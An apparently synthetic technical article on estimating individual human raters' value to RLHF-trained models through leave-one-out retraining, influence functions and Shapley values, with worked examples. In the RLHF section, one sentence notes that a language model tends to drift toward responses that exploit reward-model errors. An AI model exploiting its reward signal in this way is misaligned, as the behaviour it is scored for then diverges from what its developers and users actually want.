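# Valuing individual human raters by their measured effect on trained models

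## How a rater's judgements enter a model, and what can be measured about the rater

Developers of AI systems hire people, called raters, to label data and compare the outputs of models, and they train new models on these judgements. Raters are also called annotators, labelers or crowd workers in research papers. Data attribution is a family of statistical methods for estimating how much a given piece of training data changed a trained model. By applying these methods to all of one rater's labels, a developer can estimate that person's effect on the model, and could use the estimate to choose raters, to give some raters' labels more weight than others, or to set their pay. The idea is appealing because developers buy labels for their effect on models. The risk is that a label can change a model, and even raise its test score, for reasons that have little to do with the label being right.

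### From one choice to a trained model

Preferences between responses reach a language model mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the method into three steps. The developer trains a language model that can follow users' questions, collects human preferences and trains a reward model on them, then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn high scores from the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics problems. Raters matter most for tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer.

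*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey with the same title as Lambert's book, gives an example of a single judgement from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. A user asked whether the system knew who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another replied that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the second reply.

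The 16 raters in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) saw a query above two anonymous reports, shown side by side, and had to pick one with a radio button. They also wrote a sentence or so of justification, which the researchers used for auditing but not for training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked for more in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

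A rater's judgement is usually recorded as a preference label, which consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The label doesn't include the reason for the choice. The PRISM user may have liked the Ramaphosa reply because it was right, because it was longer, or because it included a caveat about the limits of the model's knowledge, and the label is the same in all three cases.

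The reward model turns such labels into scores. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model by swapping the final output layer for one that produces a single number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt and a response. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

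The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Training lowers the Bradley-Terry loss, which for one label is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model already scores the Ramaphosa reply 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13 and the label pushes the two scores only slightly. If it scores the Zuma reply 2 points higher instead, the loss is 2.13 and the same label pushes the scores about seven times as hard. A label's effect therefore depends both on the label itself and on what the model has already learned from other raters' labels.

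Two further features of this loss matter for valuing raters. One is that a label can only teach the model about differences it can detect between the two responses. In a simplified version, Liu and colleagues write the score as a weighted sum of features that the language model extracts from the text, and training then becomes a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. (In practice developers train the features as well, but a fact that has left no trace in the text stays out of reach either way.)

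The standard loss also contains no term for the rater's identity. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) makes this explicit by fitting the reward model to a pooled probability, which is the average over raters of the chance that each prefers one response to the other. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) objects to calling the result "human preference". He describes it as the output of a particular rule for combining raters' preferences that depends on which raters the developer sampled and on the loss.

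The last step carries the label on to the language model. The developer generates responses, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this step and the second term is a penalty for drifting away from it. Without the penalty, the language model tends to drift towards responses that exploit the reward model's errors. By this point a rater's influence is indirect, since the label has shaped a scoring function and the scoring function has shaped the model that users meet.

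There is a shorter route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the best solution to the objective above can be written as a formula in the reward, and that one can turn the formula round to express the reward through the language model's own probabilities. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

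so the developer trains the language model on preference labels directly, with no separate reward model. The assumptions about raters are the same as before, and so is the anonymity.

### The usual ways to score a rater

The standard ways to decide which raters to trust all rely on checking their labels. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) surveys these methods. The most direct is to mix questions with known answers, often labelled by experts beforehand, into the rater's work and count how many the rater gets right. Some projects tie bonuses to the result.

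Known answers are expensive, so many projects compare raters with each other instead. Raw agreement flatters everyone, because two people who guess at random between two responses will agree half of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If chance agreement were 50%, that would be a kappa of about 0.45, which sounds a good deal less impressive. Agreement can still expose a weak rater. In a Chinese news project that Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA*, describe, replacing one low-scoring rater raised the average agreement from 0.396 to 0.465 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that tolerates missing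 labels.

Raters also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to judge pairs they had already seen, without being shown their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but raters who are this inconsistent are unlikely to agree reliably with each other.

A more elaborate approach estimates the raters' errors and the correct labels together. The classic version, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that the rater will give each possible label, for each possible true label. The off-diagonal entries, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, are the rater's chances of making each mistake. These probabilities aren't known in advance, so the procedure estimates them in a loop.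 As described in *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of video clips labelled for viewers' engagement, it estimates the correct label for every clip from all the raters' labels, computes each rater's error rate against those estimates, re-estimates the labels using the error rates, and repeats until the estimates converge. For preference labels, the survey by Liu and colleagues describes a simpler related method, which multiplies the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a reliability number for each rater. A rater with a reliability of zero is equally likely to choose either response.

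Neither agreement nor Dawid-Skene needs an outside source of truth, so if most raters make the same mistake, the minority who got it right will tend to look unreliable. Klie and colleagues similarly argue that agreement shows the labelling process is consistent, which is necessary but not sufficient for good labels.

In practice, many dataset papers report few checks on their raters. Klie and colleagues examined 314 dataset papers with human labelling or checking. About half reported agreement between raters, and 9% reported control questions. Of the papers that merged several labels into one, about 1% used a statistical model of rater error. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a later audit of 2,667 labelling tasks in language-processing papers, found that only 18.7% came with any information on whether the raters had been trained. Some recent projects use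 AI to help check raters. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a language model flagged vague explanations, and the researchers then reviewed by hand the raters with many flags and deleted every label from those they confirmed as poor.

### Measuring what the labels did

A rater can pass all of these checks and still have almost no effect on the model. For example, she might answer every control question correctly but spend a month on pairs that the reward model already orders correctly by a wide margin. Another rater, with middling agreement, might have supplied the only labels on tax questions. To tell the two apart, a developer has to compare the trained model with the model that training would have produced without each rater's labels. Retraining without those labels allows a direct comparison, while influence functions are formulas that estimate the change without retraining, which takes less computation.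 Raters' contributions also overlap, and the Shapley value is one way to divide the credit among them.

The comparison can yield two numbers. The *size of effect* is how far a rater's labels move the model, in any direction. The *signed effect* is how much they improve or worsen the model's score on a *reference set*, a collection of labelled examples held out of training (usually called a validation set or test set in papers). Getting a score requires a *utility function*, the rule that turns a trained model into one number. For a reward model, a natural choice is accuracy on held-out pairs, the share in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this among the proper tests of a reward model, because a reward model's raw scores have no absolute meaning.

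A rater who disagrees with the majority can affect a reward model's scores more than one who agrees with it. Suppose ten raters judge the same pair of responses, seven choose A and three choose B, and the reward model is free to fit this pair exactly. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability of A is 0.7, which puts A ahead by 0.85 points. Removing one of the three raters who chose B increases the lead by 0.40 points, to 1.25. Removing one of the seven who chose A reduces it by 0.16 points, to 0.69.

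Whether the dissenter helped depends on the reference set and the utility function. If the reference set marks A as better in this pair, the dissenter made the model slightly worse, raising its loss on the pair from 0.25 to 0.36. If it marks B as better, the dissenter improved the model, cutting that loss from 1.50 to 1.20. If the utility function is accuracy, the dissenter's signed effect is zero in both cases, because A scores higher than B with or without the dissenter's label.

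The reference set thus decides what counts as an improvement. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, treat this as useful. A developer who wants to find raters with a weakness for long answers can build a reference set in which the preferred responses are concise, and labels that reward mere length will then show up as harmful. But the labels in the reference set often come from other raters. When Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested on the fifth, the models predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters whose labels had gone into training. A rater's signed effect in a test like that measures how much their labels help predict other raters' choices, which shows whether they help the model find the truth only to the extent that those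 choices are correct.

### Correct, learnable and popular feedback

Feedback can be correct, learnable or popular, and these properties are easy to confuse. Feedback is *correct* if it matches the facts, or the standard the raters were asked to apply. It is *learnable* if it follows a pattern that the model can pick up from its inputs with the data available. It is *popular* if it matches what most other raters would give.

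Suppose raters compare pairs of replies to people asking whether their local pharmacy opens on Sunday. One reply in each pair says yes and the other says no, and raters are asked to pick the accurate one. About half of the pharmacies do open. One rater phones each pharmacy, so her labels are correct, but a reward model cannot extend them to pharmacies it has not seen, because nothing in the text of the replies shows which pharmacies open. Most of the other raters assume that pharmacies close on Sundays and always choose "no". Their labels are popular and very easy to learn, but wrong about half of the time. One last rater always picks the longer reply, a habit that is just as easy to learn but neither popular nor correct.

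Similar raters exist in real labelling. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer, and a model can easily detect tone. On popularity, Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should know about the misconception, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers.

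A rater's correctness is the hardest of the three to define because it depends on the instructions. Raters in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) had to put the correctness of the responses first and could consider length or fluency only when the responses were otherwise tied. Raters comparing answers to coding prompts for *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) were told to ignore correctness and judge which response better suited a described user. The standard can even change within one project. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to prioritise helpfulness when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A label that followed the training instructions could therefore count against the rater on a reference set built to the evaluation standard.

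Signed effect differs from each of these properties. The rater who phones the pharmacies may have no measurable effect on the model's answers to new questions, while those who always say "no" will have a positive effect if their colleagues labelled the reference set. It is therefore unclear whether a developer who selects, weights or pays raters according to their effect on a model would favour correct feedback or feedback that is merely easy to learn or widely shared.

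## Retraining without a rater, and estimating the result with influence functions

Retraining without a rater gives a signed effect called the *leave-one-out value*. Write $D$ for the full training set, $D_r$ for the labels from rater $r$, and $U$ for the utility function, applied to whatever model comes out of training. The value of rater $r$ is then

$$v_r = U(D) - U(D \setminus D_r)$$

For the size of effect, a developer can compare the outputs of the two models instead of their scores.

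The definition works for any model and any training method, but it requires one extra training run per rater. A team of 40, like the one behind InstructGPT, needs 41 runs, and several times that if results vary enough that the developer has to average over repeated runs. The values also go out of date with each new batch of labels. Researchers have retrained small models without particular raters, but doing this for a large reward model takes much more compute, and more still if the developer also retrains the language model that learns from its scores.

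### Two raters, one of whom likes long answers

Suppose a model predicts which of two responses a rater will prefer, based only on which one is longer. Let $x$ be $+1$ if the first response is longer and $-1$ if the second is. Let $y$ be $+1$ if the rater prefers the first and $-1$ otherwise. The model predicts $y$ as $bx$, and training picks the $b$ with the smallest mean squared error. At $b = 1$ the model always predicts that the rater will prefer the longer response, and at $b = 0$ its prediction doesn't depend on length.

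Raters A and B each label 100 comparisons. A judges by correctness, which is unrelated to length in these comparisons, so the product $xy$ averages zero over A's labels. B always picks the longer response, so $xy$ is always 1. The best $b$ is the average of $xy$ over all 200 labels, which is 0.5.

The developer scores the model on a reference set whose labels follow correctness. The mean squared error there is

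$$F(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - bx)^2\big] = 1 + b^2$$

because $x^2$ and $y^2$ are always 1 and $xy$ again averages zero. Take the utility to be minus this loss. With both raters the loss is 1.25. Without A, $b$ rises to 1 and the loss to 2, so A's leave-one-out value is $+0.75$. Without B, $b$ falls to 0 and the loss to 1, so B's value is $-0.25$.

The signs are what one would hope for, but A's labels help only by diluting the effect of B's habit. The model can't detect correctness, so it learns nothing about it from A's labels. If B had been as careful as A, removing A would have changed nothing and A's value would have been zero.

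### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions come from the robust statistics of the 1970s. They estimate the effect of removing one label by calculating how the fitted model would respond to a tiny change in that label's weight, then extrapolating linearly to a weight of zero.

Let $L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)$ be the mean training loss over $n$ labels, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise it. Give label $i$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$:

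$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; L(\theta) + \varepsilon\, \ell_i(\theta)$$

Each label starts with weight $1/n$, so $\varepsilon = -1/n$ removes it. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla L(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\varepsilon$, and then setting $\varepsilon$ to zero, gives

$$H \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + g_i = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} g_i$$

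Here $g_i$ is the gradient of label $i$'s loss at $\hat\theta$, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Where the loss curves sharply, the other labels hold the parameters firmly in place and one label can't move them far. Removing the label therefore shifts the parameters by about $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g_i$. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the reference-set loss $F$ gives the estimated rise in that loss, and adding up over a rater's labels gives an estimate of the rater's leave-one-out value:

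$$\hat v_r = \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla F(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \sum_{i \in D_r} g_i$$

The product $\nabla F(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}$ is the same for every rater. Once the developer has computed it, each label requires one gradient and one dot product. The utility function must change smoothly with the parameters, which accuracy does not, so developers use the loss on the reference set instead. Signs vary between papers. Min and colleagues define influence so that a positive number means harm.

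For a preference label under the Bradley-Terry loss, the gradient is

$$g_i = -(1 - p_i)\big(\nabla r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - \nabla r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the trained reward model gives to the choice the rater actually made. A label that the model has already fitted with confidence thus has almost no estimated influence.

In the two-rater example, the gradient of one label's squared error is $-2(x_i y_i - b)$. At $b = 0.5$, these gradients add up to $+100$ for A and $-100$ for B. The Hessian is 2 and the gradient of $1 + b^2$ is 1. The estimate is therefore $\frac{1}{200} \times \frac{1}{2} \times 100 = 0.25$ for A and $-0.25$ for B.

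B's estimate is exactly right, but only because two errors cancel. The formula predicts that $b$ will fall only to 0.25 without B, when it actually falls to 0. It also treats the reference loss as a straight line, when the loss flattens out as $b$ approaches 0. For A, the two errors add up because the loss gets steeper as $b$ rises, so the estimate is a third of the true value.

The estimates sum to zero because the gradients of all the labels add up to zero at the minimum of the training loss (unless training includes a separate penalty on the parameters). If one rater's estimate is positive, another's has to be negative, however good the team is. *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression* (Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, 2019) addresses this problem in influence-based payments by adding second-order terms, which remove the constraint.

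In half of A's comparisons, the correct response happened to be the longer one. Each of those labels gets an estimated value of $-0.0025$, the same as each of B's, because each one pushes $b$ up. A's total is positive only because the other 50 labels have an estimated value of $+0.0075$ each. A developer who deleted every label with a negative estimate would throw away half of A's correct labels.

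### Making the formula affordable

The main obstacle is the Hessian. Min and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models with a technique that trains only about 42 million extra parameters and leaves the rest of the language model alone, and even then a full Hessian would have almost two quadrillion entries. They used an approximation called DataInf:

$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda} \sum_{i} \left( I - \frac{g_i g_i^\top}{\lambda + g_i^\top g_i} \right)$$

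DataInf replaces the Hessian with the average of the matrices $g_i g_i^\top$, adding a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of each so that it has an inverse. The inverse of each matrix has a simple formula, and DataInf averages these inverses instead of inverting the average. This is an approximation, but it reduces the whole calculation to dot products between gradients.

Each gradient takes up 160MB, so storing them all is difficult. Min and colleagues compress each one to 256KB by shuffling its entries, applying a random projection and summing the results in equal-sized bins, which roughly preserves dot products. For one of their training sets of 15,000 labels, this cuts storage from about 2.4TB to under 4GB, and they report a 2.5-fold speed-up over earlier methods. A rater's value is then the sum of the stored scores for that rater's labels.

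Other methods approximate the Hessian layer by layer. The best known is EK-FAC, which represents each layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) released a software library that runs EK-FAC on models of up to 110 billion parameters using four H200 GPUs. Computing power therefore no longer prevents a developer from giving every rater an influence score, at least for a reward model, but the scores may still be wrong.

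Newer methods follow the training run instead of looking only at the finished model. They start from the step at which the model saw an example and estimate how the effect of leaving that example out would have carried through every later update. Older versions assumed plain gradient descent, but developers nearly always train with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's updates. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for AdamW and tests it against replays of the same run with one example missing. The test uses Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree and is 1 when they are identical. For GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate tested, the AdamW version raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.84.

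Liu, Zhou and colleagues got a similar figure for GPT-2, 0.845, compared with 0.833 for MAGIC, a slower method from 2025. These correlations are high, but they depend heavily on how the developer trains the model. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, Deng and colleagues got a correlation of 0.67 at a very low learning rate and 0.28 at a rate 12 times higher. For a small image classifier at a high learning rate, they got 0.09. All of these tests also removed single examples, while a rater may have supplied thousands.

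### What the estimate means for a neural network

The derivation above assumed that the training loss has a single minimum and that training reached it, but neither is true of most neural networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining from the original starting weights, using five networks trained on images of handwritten digits. The rank correlations were between $-0.08$ and $0.12$, so the estimates were useless for predicting the results of retraining.

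They traced most of the gap to three causes. A network retrained from its initial weights can settle in a different minimum from one that continues from its current weights, and influence functions describe only what happens near the current weights. The constant $\lambda$, which practical versions add so that the Hessian has an inverse, pulls the estimate towards the current model. Developers also usually stop training before the model reaches a minimum, so part of the change after retraining comes from the extra training rather than from removing the example.

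What the estimates do track is something Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. For a removed label $j$ it is the model that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i(\theta, \hat\theta) - \frac{1}{n}\ell_j(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \hat\theta\|^2$$

where $D_i$ measures how far the model's prediction on example $i$ has moved from where it was. In plain terms, one takes the finished model and pushes it to do worse on label $j$ while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to where they were. Rank correlations with this quantity were between 0.52 and 0.99. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which took the method to large language models, adopted the same reading of it.

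Bae and colleagues seem right to argue that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. Min and colleagues' search for biased preference labels is a similar use. The PBRF is harder to justify as a basis for pay. If a developer tells a rater that the model would have been no worse without her, she will reasonably take this to be a claim about a model trained without her labels, which is not what the PBRF describes. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) gives further reason for caution with language models, citing several recent studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers reweighted or filtered the data.

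Retraining twice on the same data can produce different models. A large network's final weights depend on its random starting weights and also, Deng and colleagues found, to a small extent on variation in GPU arithmetic. If a rater supplied 2% of the labels, the difference between one run with her labels and one run without them may consist mostly of noise. Averaging over random seeds helps but requires more runs. Methods that follow a training run avoid this noise by holding the run fixed. Liu, Zhou and colleagues also switched off dropout (a source of randomness in training) and used higher numerical precision to detect the tiny effects of single examples. The resulting values apply only to that run, and a different seed could rank the raters differently.

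### When one rater supplied many of the labels

Removing a rater is a much bigger change than removing a label, and a linear estimate gets less accurate as the change gets bigger. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) measured this loss of accuracy in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, partly because such estimates could be used to divide credit among crowdworkers. They used logistic regression to avoid the problems of neural networks. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. Most groups contained similar examples, which should be the hardest case.

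The estimated rankings were surprisingly close to the actual ones, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. For groups formed by real crowdworkers, on a sixth dataset, the correlations were between 0.77 and 0.86. But the estimated effects were usually too small, except for groups whose removal lowers the test loss. The two raters fit this pattern, since only A's value was far too low.

In the example, the predicted shift in $b$ equals the true shift multiplied by the share of labels that remain. A supplied half of the labels, so the prediction is half the true shift. If A had been one of 40 equally productive raters, the prediction would have been only 2.5% too small. In a model with many features, however, the relevant share is of the labels that bear on the same features. Koh and colleagues show this for identical copies of one example, where the underestimate is worst when few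 remaining examples point in the same direction. The estimate for the rater with the only labels on tax questions might be far too low even if that rater contributed just 1% of the dataset, because no other labels would constrain the model on tax. Koh and colleagues also built artificial datasets on which the estimate had the wrong sign.

One remedy is to recompute the Hessian without the rater's labels and then take a single step of Newton's method from the current parameters. With squared error, this gives exactly the retrained model. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, proved how the errors grow for logistic regression on random Gaussian data. Once the removed examples outnumber the model's parameters, the gap between the influence estimate and the Newton step grows roughly with the square of the number removed, for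 the worst choice of examples. But the Newton step needs a new inverse Hessian for every rater, and few developers have enough computing power to do that for a large model.

Corrections that take less compute fix part of the problem. Rubinstein and Hopkins' *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) corrects each label's estimate for that label's own effect on the Hessian. This worked very well for removals of 0.1% to 5% of a dataset, but its guarantee assumes that the removed labels overlap little. A's 100 labels overlap completely because they all affect the same number $b$, and rescaling changes the predicted $b$ only from 0.75 to 0.751.

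*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) accounts for overlap between examples by adding a term for every pair in the group to the standard sum of individual influences. The term is positive when the two examples move the model in similar directions and negative when they move it in opposing ones. The paper tests this on groups of similar examples, across six combinations of dataset and model, by comparing the estimates with full retraining. The standard sum's rank correlation with the retraining results ranged from strong to almost none, and the extra term raised it by up to 0.67.

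Here is what the methods give for A and B, treating each rater's labels as one group:

| Method | $b$ without A | Value of A | $b$ without B | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.000 | +0.75 | 0.000 | −0.25 |
| Influence function | 0.750 | +0.25 | 0.250 | −0.25 |
| With the pairwise interaction term | 0.750 | +0.31 | 0.250 | −0.19 |
| With Richardson and colleagues' second-order terms | 0.875 | +0.52 | 0.125 | −0.23 |
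| One Newton step | 1.000 | +0.75 | 0.000 | −0.25 |

The interaction term makes B's estimate worse. It corrects the error from the curvature of the reference loss but not the error from the shortfall in $b$, and the two had cancelled by chance.

Overlap also causes problems when a developer uses the scores to choose data. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 training examples for Llama-3.1-8B, separately for each of seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence gave an average score of 57.3, compared with 63.0 for a random choice. On grade-school maths problems, the influence-based choice scored 19 and the random choice 47. Adding the interaction term raised the average for influence-based selection to 66.9. The examples with the highest individual scores tend to resemble one another, so much of the selection is redundant. Selecting raters by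 their summed influence carries the same risk.

*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a group's influence can be near zero because all of its members have weak effects or because strong effects cancel. A rater who is excellent on medicine and poor on law could therefore get the same score as one who barely affected the model. Splitting each group into two clusters and reweighting them improved the estimates, raising $R^2$ from 0.891 to 0.945 on one image dataset, although the estimates were compared with the PBRF and not with retraining.

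Redundancy between raters can also push scores down. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts and checked whether attribution methods could find the documents that had taught each one. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share that EK-FAC found fell from 0.70 to 0.45. For TRAK, another popular method, it fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. They attribute part of the failure to the loss, whose gradient contains a factor of $1 - p$ that shrinks as the model becomes confident. The Bradley-Terry gradient contains the same factor. Some drop is reasonable, because leaving out one document of 50 would change little. A rater with a score near zero may therefore have taught the model something that many colleagues also taught it.

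A developer can therefore choose among several defensible methods, whose estimates can differ by a factor of three even for A. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about the data. For example, a company that wanted to pay A less could choose the standard formula.

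## Splitting credit among raters with Shapley values

Suppose raters C and D give the same answers to the same tax questions, and nobody else labels any tax questions. A reward model trained with either rater's labels is 4 percentage points more accurate than one trained with neither, and having both adds nothing further. C's leave-one-out value is zero because D's labels remain when the developer removes C's, and D's is zero for the same reason. A developer who dismissed both raters because of those scores would lose the 4 points.

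The problem gets worse as data becomes more redundant. In an example from *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026), only three training points had nonzero leave-one-out values, and after the researchers duplicated every point, none did.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, handles this case better. If the raters join the project one at a time, a rater's Shapley value is the average change in the model's score when she joins, taken over all possible orders. C joins before D in half of the orders and earns 4 points in those, so her value is 2 points, and so is D's. More generally, if $m$ raters supply the same information and it is worth $\rho$, each gets $\rho/m$. Bai and Zhi (2026) show this for a simplified model in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*

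### The formula and its axioms

Let $N$ be the set of $n$ raters and $U(S)$ the score of a model trained only on labels from the raters in $S$. Many orders place the same colleagues ahead of rater $r$, so one can group the orders by who came first:

$$\phi_r = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{r\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[U(S \cup \{r\}) - U(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the raters in $S$ arrive before $r$. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) and *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) brought the formula to machine learning, where it is called Data Shapley.

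The Shapley value is appealing because it is the only formula that satisfies four axioms. *Efficiency* requires the raters' values to add up to the full model's score minus the score of a model trained on no labels, so a developer can divide a fixed bonus pool with nothing left over. *Symmetry* gives two raters the same value if adding either one's labels to those of any group of other raters would change the score equally. The *null player* axiom gives zero value to a rater whose labels never change the score. *Additivity* means that if the developer adds the model's scores on medical and legal questions, a rater's value for the combined score is the sum of her values for the two.

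All four axioms concern the model's score, not whether a label is right. The rater who phones every pharmacy is a null player if her labels don't help with new pharmacies, however accurate they are. Symmetry also rewards copying. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) gives the example of a data packager who duplicates a dataset and collects half of its value. A rater who copied C's answers on tax would likewise collect half of their value.

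Leave-one-out values satisfy symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity. They fail only efficiency, which Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, call the most controversial of the four axioms. Ghorbani and Zou are therefore mistaken when they argue that leave-one-out values are not equitable on the grounds that the first three axioms already determine the Shapley formula up to a constant. The sum of the values hardly matters if a developer only wants to rank raters. It matters more for pay, since leave-one-out gives C and D nothing between them for work that was worth 4 points.

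### The two raters again

To see the difference, suppose rater A judges by correctness and rater B by length. Let the utility be 1 minus the loss on the reference set, so that a model that ignores length scores 0, and assume that a model trained on no labels ignores length. The score stays at 0 with A's labels alone, falls to $-1$ with B's alone, and is $-0.25$ with both.

If A arrives first, she adds nothing and B then lowers the score by 0.25. If B arrives first, he lowers it by 1 and A then raises it by 0.75. Averaging over the two orders gives

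$$\phi_A = \frac{0 + 0.75}{2} = +0.375, \qquad \phi_B = \frac{-1 - 0.25}{2} = -0.625$$

The Shapley values add up to $-0.25$, which is correct, because the model would have been better off with no labels. The leave-one-out values, $+0.75$ and $-0.25$, add up to $+0.5$. As before, A gets all her credit from diluting B's habit.

### One player per rater, or one per label

The calculation above treats each rater as a single player whose labels are all added at once. In game theory, this approach goes back at least to *The Shapley group value* (2014), which replaces a group with one player. The alternative is to compute a Shapley value for every label and add up the values of each rater's labels.

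The two approaches can give very different answers. With 200 separate labels as players, A's total is $+0.95$ and B's is $-1.20$. A's labels are balanced, so they contribute nothing if they are added first as a block. When labels are added one at a time, those of A's that contradict B's habit are usually added when the model already favours length, and they get about $+0.031$ each. A's other 50 labels get $-0.012$ each, as do all of B's.

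Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, favour adding up the individual values. When each group is treated as one player, its value depends on how everyone else's data is grouped in the records. If B's labels were listed under two accounts of 50 labels each, A's value would rise from 0.375 to 0.546, although no label had changed. Contributors can also exploit this by splitting their own data among false identities. Lee and colleagues add an axiom that forbids this dependence and prove that only the sum of the individual values satisfies both it and suitable group versions of the other four axioms.

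That is a good argument about pay, since a rater's income shouldn't depend on how her employer organises its data. For deciding whether to keep a rater, one player per rater seems more natural, because the developer gains or loses all of her labels at once. It also avoids scoring reward models trained on only a few labels. Single-label values depend partly on such scores, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the score of a language model trained on so little data may not mean much.

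### Estimating the values

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a trained model for every possible group of contributors. One Shapley valuation of preference datasets had nine contributors, which form 512 groups. Forty raters form about 1.1 trillion, so researchers estimate the values by sampling. They put the raters in a random order, add their labels one rater at a time, retrain at each step and record the change in score. They then repeat this with new orders and average each rater's changes.

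One order of 40 raters takes 40 training runs, about as many as leave-one-out needs in total. Jia and colleagues state how many orders guarantee a given accuracy:

$$m = \frac{2R^2 n}{\epsilon^2} \log \frac{2n}{\delta}$$

Here $R$ is the range of the utility function, $\epsilon$ is the permitted error over all raters together (the square root of the summed squared errors), and $\delta$ is the chance of exceeding it. For 40 raters, a score between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 59,000 orders, or 2.4 million training runs. The guarantee covers the worst case, and fewer runs will often be enough, but even a thousand would be impractical for a large reward model.

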